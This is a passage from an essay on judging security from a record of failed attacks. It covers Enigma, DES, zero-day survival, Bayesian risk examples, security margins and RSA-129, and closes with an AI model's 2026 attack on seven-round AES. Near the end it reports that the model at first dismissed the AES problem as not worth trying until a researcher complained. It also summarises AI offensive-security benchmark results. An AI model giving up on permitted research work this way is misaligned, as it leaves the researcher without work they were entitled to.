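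Knight and Leveson studied people who wrote programs. People who look for flaws in other people's work might behave differently, but I would be surprised if they were much more independent of one another.

Cryptographers tend to read the same textbooks, learn the same published attacks and use the same software, so they could easily overlook the same things.

Checking whether two teams are independent takes a lot of evidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. The buyer's problem is milder. If his two teams were independent, both would miss the same flaw about one time in a hundred. To distinguish that rate from three in a hundred, he would have to test both teams on several hundred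 systems whose flaws he already knew.

Cheap AI labour makes the question more pressing. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. A buyer can now order a hundred AI reviews as easily as one. If the same model does them all, they will probably share its gaps in knowledge, so he should treat them more like one long review than a hundred separate ones. He would do better to vary the methods and the reviewers' backgrounds. The seed puzzle suggests that not telling new reviewers what earlier ones believed can also help.

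### Attackers who succeed and say nothing

The survival formula assumes that the buyer would have heard about a successful attack. Suppose instead that an attacker who finds a flaw makes it public with probability s. The buyer then hears of an existing flaw with probability d × s. With d = 0.9 and s = 0.5, that is 0.45, and hearing nothing lowers his estimate that a flaw exists from 30 percent to only 19 percent. Nearly 16 of those 19 percentage points come from cases where somebody has found the flaw and kept it secret.

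In wartime, s can be close to zero. The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose army version had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings. Polish mathematicians began to read Enigma messages around the start of 1933 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. During the war, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read Enigma traffic on a large scale, and the Allies went to great lengths to hide this. When a decrypted message revealed the position of a supply convoy, they often flew an aircraft within sight of the convoy before attacking, so that the Germans would blame air reconnaissance.

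German naval commanders came to suspect that Enigma had been broken and ordered several inquiries. The investigators blamed spies, radar or radio direction-finding, and concluded that the machine was sound. Some German cryptographers knew that an enemy could break Enigma in theory, but they thought nobody would make the enormous effort. In February 1942 the navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version with a fourth wheel, which kept Bletchley Park from reading their messages for about ten months. Most of the public learned of the codebreaking only in 1974, when the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*.

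Many extremely able people attacked Enigma, so d was high. But the Germans' years without news of a break were almost worthless as evidence, because the people most likely to break the machine had the strongest reason to hide their success. The Germans could have learned more from their lost ships and submarines, so the Allies worked hard to supply other explanations for the losses.

Designers sometimes keep quiet as well. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s with advice from the NSA, and it became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. IBM and the NSA kept the design principles of its eight fixed substitution tables secret, and outsiders wondered whether the tables hid a weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that studies how differences between two messages carry through to their enciphered forms.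 It defeated several other ciphers, including FEAL, published in 1987, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir's attack on full DES needed about 140 trillion (2^47) messages of the attacker's choosing, and they found that DES would have been much weaker with randomly chosen tables.

Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained why in 1994. The IBM team had known about the technique by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA they kept it secret, because it was powerful against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries by publishing it.

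For about sixteen years, academic cryptographers tested ciphers without a major technique that a few people at IBM and the NSA already had. Users of DES benefited from the secret without knowing it. Anyone who trusted a cipher like FEAL because academics had not broken it was relying on people who did not yet know the technique. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also could not tell whether the unexplained tables were a backdoor or a defence, and a similar problem arose later with the NIST seeds.

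### How long privately known flaws stay private

Secret flaws are easier to count in software, where there is a market for them. Criminals, governments and specialist companies buy zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's maker does not know about, and exploits, which are programs that use them. A zero-day loses much of its value once the maker learns of it and repairs the software, so anyone who holds one has good reason to keep it secret.

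In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of a private group's collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit and its vulnerability remained publicly unknown for 6.9 years after the private discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of the vulnerabilities in a typical stockpile within a year.

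At that rate, a year without a public report is very weak evidence. If a buyer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his software contains a vulnerability of this sort, such a year should lower his estimate only to about 29 percent.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found more rediscovery. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, also in 2017, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent had a second, independent discoverer within a year. Ablon and Bogart's flaws, by contrast, came from one group of skilled exploit writers and may have been unusually hard for outsiders to rediscover. Even at 20 percent, though, a quiet year would lower the buyer's estimate only from 30 percent to about 25.5 percent.

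### Failed attempts that nobody publishes

People who fail to break a system usually don't report it. Editors and reviewers want attacks that work, so a cryptographer who spends six months on a cipher without getting anywhere seldom writes a paper about it. Some cryptographers started CFAIL, a conference for failed approaches, in 2019, but papers about failed attacks remain uncommon.

Unpublished failures can make a record look weaker than it is, since the real effort may be much greater than the published effort. They also make the effort hard to interpret. A buyer who hears that ten good teams have looked at a cipher can't tell whether they tried ten different ideas or each spent a month on the same one. In the first case d might be high, while in the second the last nine teams may have added almost nothing. The teams can't tell either, so they may repeat searches that others have already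 completed.

### What a usable record would state

To estimate the detection probability, a buyer needs to know who tried to break the system, what tools and access they had, which approaches they took, how long they worked, and what they would have gained or lost by reporting a success. He can reason from a statement like "Two specialists in this family of ciphers had the full design, spent six months on these four lines of attack, and were free to publish whatever they found." The claim that "experts have studied it for twenty years" covers a much longer period but lacks these details.

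In early 2026 such a record for the NIST seeds would have listed Solinas, a few amateur investigators and an unknown number of password crackers. Nearly all of them were guessing English phrases, and the bounty hunters had been searching for less than three years. The prize and the fame gave them good reason to announce an answer, so a reader could have been fairly confident that none of them had found one. The reader would also have seen that hardly anyone had looked for a different kind of origin.

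No record of attacks can be complete, because attackers who work in secret will not contribute to it. But the buyer can ask who would profit from breaking the system secretly. If an experimental signature scheme protects nothing yet, a break is worth more published than kept secret. The lack of a published break is then fairly good evidence of security, provided capable researchers have studied the scheme. Once governments and banks depend on it, a secret break becomes far more valuable, and the lack of a published one is weaker evidence.

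## What a jump in attacker strength does to the old record

Suppose the buyer of a cipher has a full record of the attacks on it. He knows who attacked it, what they tried and how long they worked, and he is sure that they would have published a break. Then attackers become much stronger. Everything in the record is still true and the cipher hasn't changed, but the people who failed to break it were much weaker than the people who will try next.

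A rise in attacker strength counts as a jump if attackers can now find flaws that earlier attackers could not. How much the buyer should worry depends on how common such flaws are and on what has made the attackers stronger.

### How attackers become stronger

Reliability engineers describe a machine by how long it is likely to run before it fails. For security, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that time be replaced by the effort an attacker has to spend, including money, time, experience and ability. An owner who wants to know whether a system will last ten years then has to estimate both how much effort a breach takes and how much effort attackers will spend in those ten years. A jump in attacker strength can change either estimate.

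Cheaper computing is the easiest change to foresee. If an attacker can only try keys one after another, each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the work, so a million-fold increase in computing power offsets about 20 bits. Suppose attackers today can search at most 2^80 keys, and the same money buys twice as much computing every two years. It will then be 96 years before anyone can search all 128-bit keys. Designers can allow for this from the start, but the forecast covers only attacks that are already known.

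A new idea can reduce the work an attack takes by any amount, as differential cryptanalysis did for attacks on the cipher FEAL. Nobody can estimate the effect of such an idea before someone has it. A buyer can only count how often such ideas have appeared in the past.

Attackers can also become more skilled or more persistent. If experts had a 4.5 percent chance of finding a flaw, then at a steady rate of discovery, attackers who are no more skilled but do a hundred times as much work have a 99 percent chance of finding it. Software testers saw something similar when they began running fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. Fuzzers have exposed thousands of flaws in widely used free software.

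Attacker skill is measurable but has been hard to forecast. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported leading AI models' results on the security company's private hacking tests. On the hardest tasks, which involved chaining several vulnerabilities or working out undocumented protocols, the average success rate stayed near zero until the middle of 2025 and reached roughly 60 percent by late autumn. A score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding, so anyone who watched only the hardest tasks had almost no warning. Scores on the easy and medium tasks gave more warning, because they had been rising steadily for 18 months.

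Wider access is the change a defender can best prepare for. If attackers have so far worked without the source code, the design or a copy of the device, the owner can give all of these to his own testers. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle have already done this. It is harder to test for access gained by bribing or blackmailing staff, both of which Littlewood and colleagues counted as attacks.

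The number of attackers can also grow, since it depends on what an attack costs compared with what it earns. Suppose breaking into a small firm's network would earn a thief $5,000 but takes $20,000 worth of expert labour. No expert has a reason to try, which alone may explain the firm's clean record. If the cost of the labour falls to $500, thousands of such firms become worth attacking at about the same time. Owners can estimate fairly well whether their systems are worth attacking, since they know roughly what a thief could earn and can follow the price of attacks. In Irregular's view, by late 2025 some techniques once associated with top experts and well-funded states were starting to come within reach of many more groups.

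### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A buyer thinks a new cipher has a 50 percent chance of being sound, a 30 percent chance of having a shallow flaw, which today's attackers could find, and a 20 percent chance of having a deep flaw, which only much stronger attackers could find. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume no cipher has both flaws. Experts then attack the cipher for many years. They would miss a shallow flaw 5 percent of the time and a deep flaw every time.

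Out of a thousand such ciphers, 500 are sound, 300 have a shallow flaw and 200 have a deep one. The experts break 285 of the 300 with shallow flaws. That leaves 715 survivors, of which 15 have a shallow flaw and 200 a deep one.

At their old strength, attackers can break only 15 of the surviving ciphers, so the buyer's risk is 15/715, or about 2 percent. Once attackers can exploit deep flaws, they can break all 215 flawed survivors, and the risk is 215/715, or about 30 percent. The risk rises about fourteenfold because attackers are stronger, even though nobody has learned anything new about the cipher.

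Now suppose attackers of the new strength re-test the same cipher, with an 80 percent chance of finding a flaw of either kind if it has one. They would miss 43 of the 215 flawed ciphers. If the buyer's cipher survives, the chance that it has a flaw is 43/543, or about 8 percent.

| | Before any attack | After the old record | After unlimited scrutiny at the old strength | After the old record and one re-test |
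|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 70% | 71% | 92% |
| Shallow flaw | 30% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Deep flaw | 20% | 28% | 29% | 7% |
| Either flaw | 50% | 30% | 29% | 8% |

The old record is still worth something after the jump. With it, the buyer puts the chance of a flaw at 30 percent, rather than the 50 percent he would assume without it. His estimate is lower because the experts got rid of nearly all the ciphers with shallow flaws, which the new attackers could also have exploited.

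More attacks at the old strength would add little to the record's value. Another thousand years of them could at most break the last 15 ciphers with shallow flaws, which would lower the chance of a flaw from 30 percent to 29. The record so far has multiplied the odds that the cipher is sound by a Bayes factor of 2.3, and further work at the old strength cannot raise that factor above 2.5. This limit is one divided by 0.4, the share of flaws that are deep.

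A re-test has a Bayes factor of 5. One re-test would bring a buyer with no old record from 50 percent down to 17 percent, which is lower than any amount of the old kind of scrutiny could bring him. If the re-test takes a month, that month gives him more evidence than decades of weaker attacks. This assumes that he is right about the 80 percent, and he may know less about the new attackers than he did about the old ones.

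### Can anyone know how many flaws are deep?

The buyer's figure of 30 percent depends heavily on the share of deep flaws. Nobody can count deep flaws before the jump because, by definition, nobody can find them yet. The next table varies that share and keeps the example's other numbers fixed.

| Share of flaws that are deep | Chance of a flaw after the old record | After unlimited scrutiny at the old strength | After the old record and one re-test |
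|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| 40% | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| 80% | 45% | 44% | 14% |

After a jump in attacker strength, two reasonable people could look at the same clean record and put the chance of a flaw at 6 percent and 45 percent. One clean re-test would lower their estimates to 1 percent and 14 percent, and their disagreement would matter much less in practice.

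The record cannot settle the argument, but years without a break should make a buyer somewhat more suspicious that any flaws in this kind of cipher are deep. Suppose he thinks the share is equally likely to be 10 percent or 80 percent. If the cipher survives the old attackers, he should raise his probability that the share is 80 percent from 50 to about 61 percent, because a cipher is more likely to survive when its flaws are hard to find.

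Earlier jumps are a better guide. When cryptographers learned a powerful new technique, it broke some of the ciphers that had survived until then, and the proportion it broke gives a rough idea of what to expect from the next technique. Another clue is how hard the known flaws were to find. If the latest flaws in similar systems took experts years to find, there are probably others a little beyond the experts' reach. Littlewood and Strigini cited debugging data which suggest that faults that hardly ever show up in ordinary use can make up a large part of the total, though an attacker who reads the code might find some of them quickly.

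This doesn't give a precise number, but it may be enough to distinguish a share of 2 percent from one of 40 percent, which is most of what the buyer needs.

### Does a clean record still suggest good design?

In the example, surviving the old attacks raised the chance of a deep flaw from 20 to 28 percent, because each cipher had at most one flaw and the attacks eliminated the ciphers with shallow ones. Real systems can have both kinds, and careless designers probably leave more of both. If so, a clean record is evidence that the designers were careful, and therefore that the system has fewer deep flaws.

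In another invented example of how much this might help, half of all systems come from careful teams and half from careless ones. A careful team's system has a 10 percent chance of a shallow flaw and, independently, a 10 percent chance of a deep one. For a careless team's system, the chances are 70 percent and 50 percent. Before any attack, a system has a 30 percent chance of a deep flaw. As before, the old attackers find 95 percent of shallow flaws and no deep ones. A system that survives them has a 73 percent chance of coming from a careful team, which lowers its chance of a deep flaw to 21 percent.

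So attackers who cannot find deep flaws can still give the buyer some reason to think there isn't one. But even endless scrutiny at the old strength would lower the chance of a deep flaw only to 20 percent, and a buyer who knew for certain that the team was careful would still face a 10 percent chance.

How far shallow and deep flaws go together depends on how the system came to survive. If it withstood every attack from the first day, its designers were probably skilled. If it survived only after a series of repairs, its survival is much weaker evidence of their skill. Schneier's client, for example, had a cipher that withstood analysis only after reviewers had pointed out the holes in earlier versions. Fixing those holes made the cipher harder to break without making its designer more skilled. Similarly, a designer who checks his work against a published list of attacks may end up with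 no shallow flaws and the usual number of deep ones.

The best case is when the designers know more than the attackers. IBM's team protected DES against differential cryptanalysis about sixteen years before academics published the technique. A flaw of that kind would have been deep for the academics, but the designers could see it. The buyer therefore has good reason to ask what the designers knew, as well as what the attackers tried.

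### When a small discount is enough

A buyer can reasonably trust an old record almost as much as before if the earlier attackers were about as able as the new ones, because the new ones are likely to find few flaws that the earlier ones could not. If the best cryptographers have studied a cipher for decades and only the price of computing has changed, the buyer can work out how many more keys an attacker can now afford to try and check whether the key is still long enough.

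A jump in strength may also be limited to some tasks. In late 2025 Irregular found that AI models did well on well-defined puzzles but still struggled to keep a long, open-ended intrusion on course, partly because they lost track of what they had already learned about a network. A defence that relied on reverse engineering being tedious had lost more of its value than one that relied on long operations being hard to run. Irregular was wary of treating those limits as stable, and a defender who relied on them would have needed to keep checking that they still held.

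The case for heavily discounting an old record is strongest when the system received little scrutiny. Most software and most ciphers have received far less than DES or AES. If only a few competent people ever examined a system, many of its flaws may be deep in the sense used here, even though a strong attacker would find them easily.

New ideas justify a large discount for a different reason. They tend to apply to a whole family of designs, so a buyer who spread his risk over several similar ciphers could lose all of them at once. Some of the work in a record of failed attacks may also be useful to the next attacker. Littlewood and colleagues gave the example of someone who has tried many of the possible passwords on a system without success. She could sell her list of failures to another attacker, who would then need less effort. Published partial attacks on a cipher can also help newcomers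 by showing them where to start.

For a typical system, which a moderate number of competent people have examined, starting with the large discount seems safer. The buyer can reduce it when he learns more about the jump or when someone re-tests the system. If he starts with the small discount and is wrong, he may find out through a successful attack.

### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. A book that has been in print for forty years, for example, will probably stay in print longer than one published last spring. In the simplest form of the rule, a thing's expected future life equals its present age. If this held for ciphers, one that had survived attack for thirty years could be expected to survive about thirty more, and nobody would need to ask whether it had deep flaws.

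Whether the Lindy effect holds depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that something ends, given that it has lasted until now. If the rate is constant and known, as it is for a radioactive atom of a known kind, age makes no difference. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that a constant rate is enough if nobody knows its size, although people often assume that the rate must fall with age. The longer something survives, the less likely it is to have a high rate. In this case, survival changes the observer's estimate of the rate without making the thing itself more robust.

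If all constant rates seem equally likely at the start, the formula for failure-free software, t0/(t0 + t), applies here too, so a cipher that has lasted thirty years has an even chance of lasting thirty more. Ord also shows that the effect persists when the hazard increases with time, even as a high power of time. It disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it roughly does for people in later life.

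To add a jump to this model, suppose that after t0 years every possible hazard rate becomes m times as large. The chance of lasting another t years is then t0/(t0 + mt). With a tenfold jump, the thirty-year-old cipher has an even chance of lasting only three more years. Its age still matters, since a three-year-old cipher would have an even chance of lasting only 3.6 more months after the same jump.

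That calculation overstates the value of the old record for deep flaws. Attackers of the old strength could not find a deep flaw, so the hazard rate from deep flaws was zero, and ten times zero is still zero. The rate for stronger attackers has to be estimated from other evidence, because the cipher's age gives no direct evidence about it.

Steady growth in attacker strength can reduce the value of the old record as much as a sudden jump. If attackers double their effort every year, the coming year will bring about as much effort as all the previous years combined. With effort in place of time, the same formula gives the cipher about an even chance of surviving the year. That holds whether the cipher is ten years old or thirty, as Ord's result for exponential growth implies.

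### Gott's argument from age

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. He first used it in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If his visit came at no special moment, there was an even chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case the Wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. The Wall fell twenty years later. Under Gott's rule, the probability that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). With 95 percent confidence, its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age.

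The rule has done well in some tests. Ord recounts that 44 plays were running in New York when Gott published it in 1993, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95 percent range.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that such tests don't support the way Gott uses the rule. The rule holds for things picked at random from those in progress, whatever their age, and in that form it amounts to saying that half of them are in the first half of their lives. Once the observer knows a particular thing's age, the forecast depends on what he knows about things of that sort. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of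 doing so, so the bets should have looked attractive to him. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Caves accepts the rule as the best available when the observer cannot identify any relevant time scale. A dog's normal lifespan provides an obvious one. A recent jump in attacker strength provides one for a cipher, because it gives a reason to expect any break to come soon after the jump. Gott's assumption that the observer is asking at an ordinary moment also fails when someone asks about a cipher just after attackers have become stronger. Caves adds that current information about a thing is usually more useful for predicting its future than the observer's prior beliefs. A buyer should therefore give more weight to news about attackers than to the cipher's age.

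### "Proven in use" when the use changes

Engineers often accept a component partly because it is "proven in use", meaning that it has worked for a long time somewhere else. That record can mislead when conditions change. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 because it reused software that had always worked on Ariane 4, and the new rocket's faster trajectory produced a number too large for the software to handle.

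Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operating experience only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They think one could reasonably call this too strict. A small change seldom ruins a system's reliability, so experience from before the change is still relevant. It is somewhat less relevant than before, but it is hard to say by how much.

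A record of safe use supports confidence for a shorter time when a system is used more each year, even if each use is as safe as before. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) considers an assessor who is 90 percent sure at the start that a self-driving vehicle has no dangerous fault. After some amount of driving without a mishap, he can be about 94 percent confident that five times as much further driving will also be free of mishaps. With a fixed number of vehicles, one safe year therefore covers the next five. If a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, one safe year covers only about the next year and a half, because the larger fleet does the same amount of driving in less time. A growing number of attackers would shorten a cipher's safe period in a similar way, even if none of them was stronger than before.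 Bishop and colleagues add that their result is valid only while neither the vehicle nor the way it is used changes.

A change in the kind of use can do much more harm. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied systems that have to respond to several kinds of event, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of event. If real events occur in the same proportions as the tests, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than about once in a thousand events. But only six of the tests covered the rarest kind. If that kind turns out to make up about 10 percent of real events, instead of the 0.2 percent the engineers had assumed, the bound rises to about 40 failures in a thousand.

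The reason is that six clean tests rule out very little. A system that failed on 39 percent of such events would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all six. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest treating the change as a loss of relevant tests, and by their approximate formula the 3,000 tests now count as about 59. Another 300 tests of the rare event would have kept the bound close to two in a thousand.

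Emergencies in a reactor happen in whatever proportions nature and the operators produce, but an attacker who knows which kind of event the testers neglected can cause that kind every time. Only the six tests of that kind then count, and the bound is 39 percent. If the attacker has invented something that nobody tested, there is no bound. Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1993 that attackers give up on methods that have failed and think of others, so security never has the fixed pattern of use that reliability engineers depend on. They were not sure that the difference was fundamental, since an owner who meets an unforeseen input may not care whether an attacker or bad luck produced it. The difference matters a good deal to a buyer with an old record, because new attackers have the least reason to repeat the methods in that record.

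*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tries to estimate how much old experience is worth when there is some reason to think that the new conditions are no worse. Its example is a self-driving vehicle that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is at least as safe. On those assumptions, 1,000 traffic situations without a failure in winter are worth about 120 in summer. If the vehicle has also handled 200 summer situations without a failure, adding the 1,000 from winter raises the assessor's guaranteed minimum confidence from 84 percent to 90 percent. With more winter driving, that confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's assumptions and not on how long the vehicle drove in winter. The value of the old record in the cipher example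 is limited for much the same reason.

Salako and colleagues found that more experience in an old environment can make a safety claim about a new one harder to support. They calculated how many safe miles a vehicle must drive in a new city to support a fixed safety claim, given its safe miles in an old one. In some of their cases, more old miles at first reduce the number of new miles needed, but past a certain point the number rises again without limit. This happens because their method assumes the worst case consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Unless the assessor has ruled it out, that includes a vehicle that is almost perfect in the old city and poor in the new one, and more safe miles in the old city make that description fit better. The assessor can avoid this problem with evidence that the two cities are alike in the relevant ways. Similarly, a buyer would need a reason to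 think that a cipher that is excellent against weak attackers is also good against strong ones, and more failed attacks by weak attackers would not provide that reason.

These methods also give the old record too much credit after a jump in attacker strength. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a move from winter to the easier conditions of summer, whereas a buyer whose attackers have become stronger faces worse conditions than before. He therefore can't count 1,000 old situations as equivalent to 120 new ones, as they do. Inferring from harsh conditions to milder ones is much safer. Salako and colleagues count deliberately harsh testing as a legitimate ground for confidence in milder use, and a cipher that has survived the strongest attackers available should likewise survive weaker ones.

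## Security margins in ciphers

A buyer who knows only that nobody has broken a cipher can't tell how close the attackers came. For many ciphers, cryptographers also attack deliberately weakened versions and publish how far they get. The security margin is the gap between the best known attack and what an attacker would need to break the full cipher. When attackers become much stronger, that margin shrinks, and the buyer can ask how much will be left.

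### Bits and rounds

Cryptographers measure the work an attack requires in bits. An attack of n bits takes about 2^n operations, each roughly equal to enciphering one block of text. Attackers should have no better way to break a cipher with a 128-bit key than trying the keys one after another, up to 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Academics count any method that takes fewer operations as an attack, even if nobody could ever carry it out.

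A thousandfold gain in an attacker's computing power reduces a cipher's security by about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a designer of the hash function BLAKE2, noted in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that Bitcoin's miners were computing about 2^74 hashes every ten minutes. At that rate, 2^128 operations would take them around 2^38 years, or 275 billion years. With a thousand times the computing power, they would still need 275 million years. The time would fall to a few months only after four such gains. A 128-bit key can therefore withstand a very large increase in computing power, as long as the attacker has to try every key.

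The other measure is the number of rounds. Symmetric ciphers, in which the sender and the receiver share one key, usually scramble a message by repeating the same short series of steps, called a round. AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and adds key material, but the last round skips the mixing. After two or three rounds, patterns in the input still show in the output. More rounds hide them better but make the cipher slower.

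Cryptanalysts therefore attack versions with fewer rounds and see how the cost grows. These are some published attacks on AES-128:

| Rounds | Operations | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16.5 | 2019 |
| 6 | 2^44 | 2000 |
| 7 | 2^89 to 2^91 | 2026 |
| 10 (the full cipher) | 2^126.2 | 2011 |

A laptop could carry out the first attack. The last attack saves less than two bits of work over trying every key and needs 2^88 messages and their enciphered forms, so Aumasson thinks it would take more resources in practice than trying every key.

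He describes reduced-round attacks as negative results that cryptographers can publish as positive ones. Someone who has failed to break all ten rounds of a cipher can still publish an attack on seven. Such papers partly make up for the shortage of papers about failed attacks, since the buyer can see who tried and where they got stuck. An algorithm with no published attacks is in a worse position, because probably nobody has looked at it closely. Some candidates in cryptographic competitions lost their place partly for that reason.

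Progress against a cipher can look very different when measured in bits rather than rounds. ChaCha is a widely used cipher with 20 rounds and a 256-bit key. *6 years after too much crypto* (Aumasson, 2025) reports that since 2019 the work needed to attack seven rounds had fallen from 2^238 to 2^148, and the work needed to attack six rounds from 2^127 to 2^57. Nobody had published an attack on eight. Attackers had gained 90 bits against seven rounds and 70 against six, although published attacks reached no more rounds than they had six years earlier. If computing power doubles every two years, faster hardware alone would take 180 years to provide 90 bits.

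A 40-bit margin for faster computers would have been enough for that purpose, but it would have given little protection against new methods of attack. ChaCha's 13 rounds beyond the seventh gave much better protection, because a method that works on seven rounds often fails on eight. But nobody can calculate in advance how many more rounds the next method will break.

### The RSA-129 forecast

Cryptographers have sometimes misjudged a security margin by an enormous factor. RSA, one of the first public-key systems, uses a published number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message enciphered with a 129-digit number, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first person to read it. One of the inventors, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least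 40 quadrillion years by the best method known. He assumed a computer that could do each basic step, multiplying two numbers of that size and then dividing, in a nanosecond.

*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* describes how Atkins, Graff and colleagues found the factors of RSA-129 in April 1994. The title is the hidden message. About 600 volunteers lent the team more than 1,600 computers, and the main part of the work took just under 220 days. The team estimated the total computation at 4,000 to 6,000 mips years, where one mips year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions per second.

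Faster computers do not explain why Rivest was wrong. He had assumed an attacker with a machine that Atkins and colleagues rated at about 3 million mips and that still seemed fanciful in 1994. The machines that did the work averaged 7,000 to 10,000 mips in total, so his would have been 300 to 450 times as fast as all of them together.

A technique from the 1980s would probably have found the factors on Rivest's own machine in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he estimated. The team called this gain of nearly 58 bits "due solely to improved factoring methods". The volunteers used a different method, the quadratic sieve, which might have finished in less than a day on his machine. That would raise the gain to about 64 bits.

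Hardware contributed much less. A good minicomputer of 1977 ran at about one mips and would have needed 4,000 to 6,000 years to do what the volunteers did in seven months. Faster machines, and far more of them, therefore contributed about 13 bits.

Rivest may have miscounted the zeros in his estimate. Atkins and colleagues worked out that the fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 needed only a tenth as many steps as his figure implies, and he couldn't remember how he had arrived at it. Correcting such a slip would remove only about three bits of the error. The inventors' full paper on RSA, published in 1978, already used a much lower estimate, based on a better method from unpublished work by Richard Schroeppel.

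Forecasts were fairly accurate as long as the method stayed the same. Researchers had predicted from a 116-digit factorization that a 120-digit number would take about 950 mips years, and it took 825. Scaling that result up to 129 digits gives about 4,200 mips years, which is at the low end of what the 129-digit factorization took. The team that factored the 129-digit number estimated that a 512-bit number, the size many RSA users relied on at the time, would take at least 500,000 mips years with their own program. But they expected a newer method to do better and chose not to make a firm prediction. Another team factored a 512-bit number with the newer method in 1999.

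### AES-128 in July 2026

Nobody had improved the best attack of its kind on seven-round AES-128 since 2013. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had done so, and had also found an attack on the HAWK signature scheme. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* gives the details. The 2013 attack needed about 2^99 operations, and the new one needs between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster. In bits, the gain is close to that from a thousandfold increase in an attacker's computing power.

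By Aumasson's figure, Bitcoin miners were already computing nearly 2^90 hashes a year in 2019, so the attack's 2^89 operations are no longer unimaginable. The attack is still impossible because the attacker must persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. Even then, it works only about 63 percent of the time. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), transmitting that many messages at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, also wrote that the attack would not happen.

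The new attack needs the same number of messages as the old one, so Nasr and Carlini concede that its overall complexity has not improved. An attacker can reduce the number of messages by using more memory. If the aim is to minimize the largest of the three requirements (messages, operations and memory), the best figure falls from 2^99 to 2^96.3, an improvement by a factor of six or seven.

The speedup is also hard to confirm because nobody can run either attack. Nasr and Carlini timed the main components of both on the same computer. Based on those timings, the new attack would be about 360 times faster than the 2013 version as published, or about 115 times faster if the old attack had the same programming improvements.

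Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude at first would not engage with the problem. Early runs ended with messages such as "there's nothing easy to find" and "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". After a researcher complained that models don't even try such problems, Claude rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and found some for six rounds. The researcher then asked for seven. Over the next three days he sent only three substantive messages, one to stop Claude from switching to a different cipher. By the end of those three days Claude had the central idea, and it spent a few more days refining the attack.

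The search cost about $100,000 in computing. Checking it took two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, nearly a month. They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, where it recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES they recovered all 50 keys they tried, but they used their knowledge of each key to skip two steps that would take too much computation to run. They also had a computer check a proof that wrong guesses would rarely look right, although the proof assumes that wrong guesses behave randomly. Nasr and Carlini wrote that they could have finished the paper ten times sooner if a computer could have checked the entire attack.

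Like many human experts, Claude had inferred that further work on AES seemed pointless because the cipher had survived more scrutiny than any other of its kind. That record was a poor guide to seven-round AES, where anyone who could keep looking for a week could have found a better attack, though it may still be reliable for the full cipher.

### LEA, Serpent and the limits of a reputation

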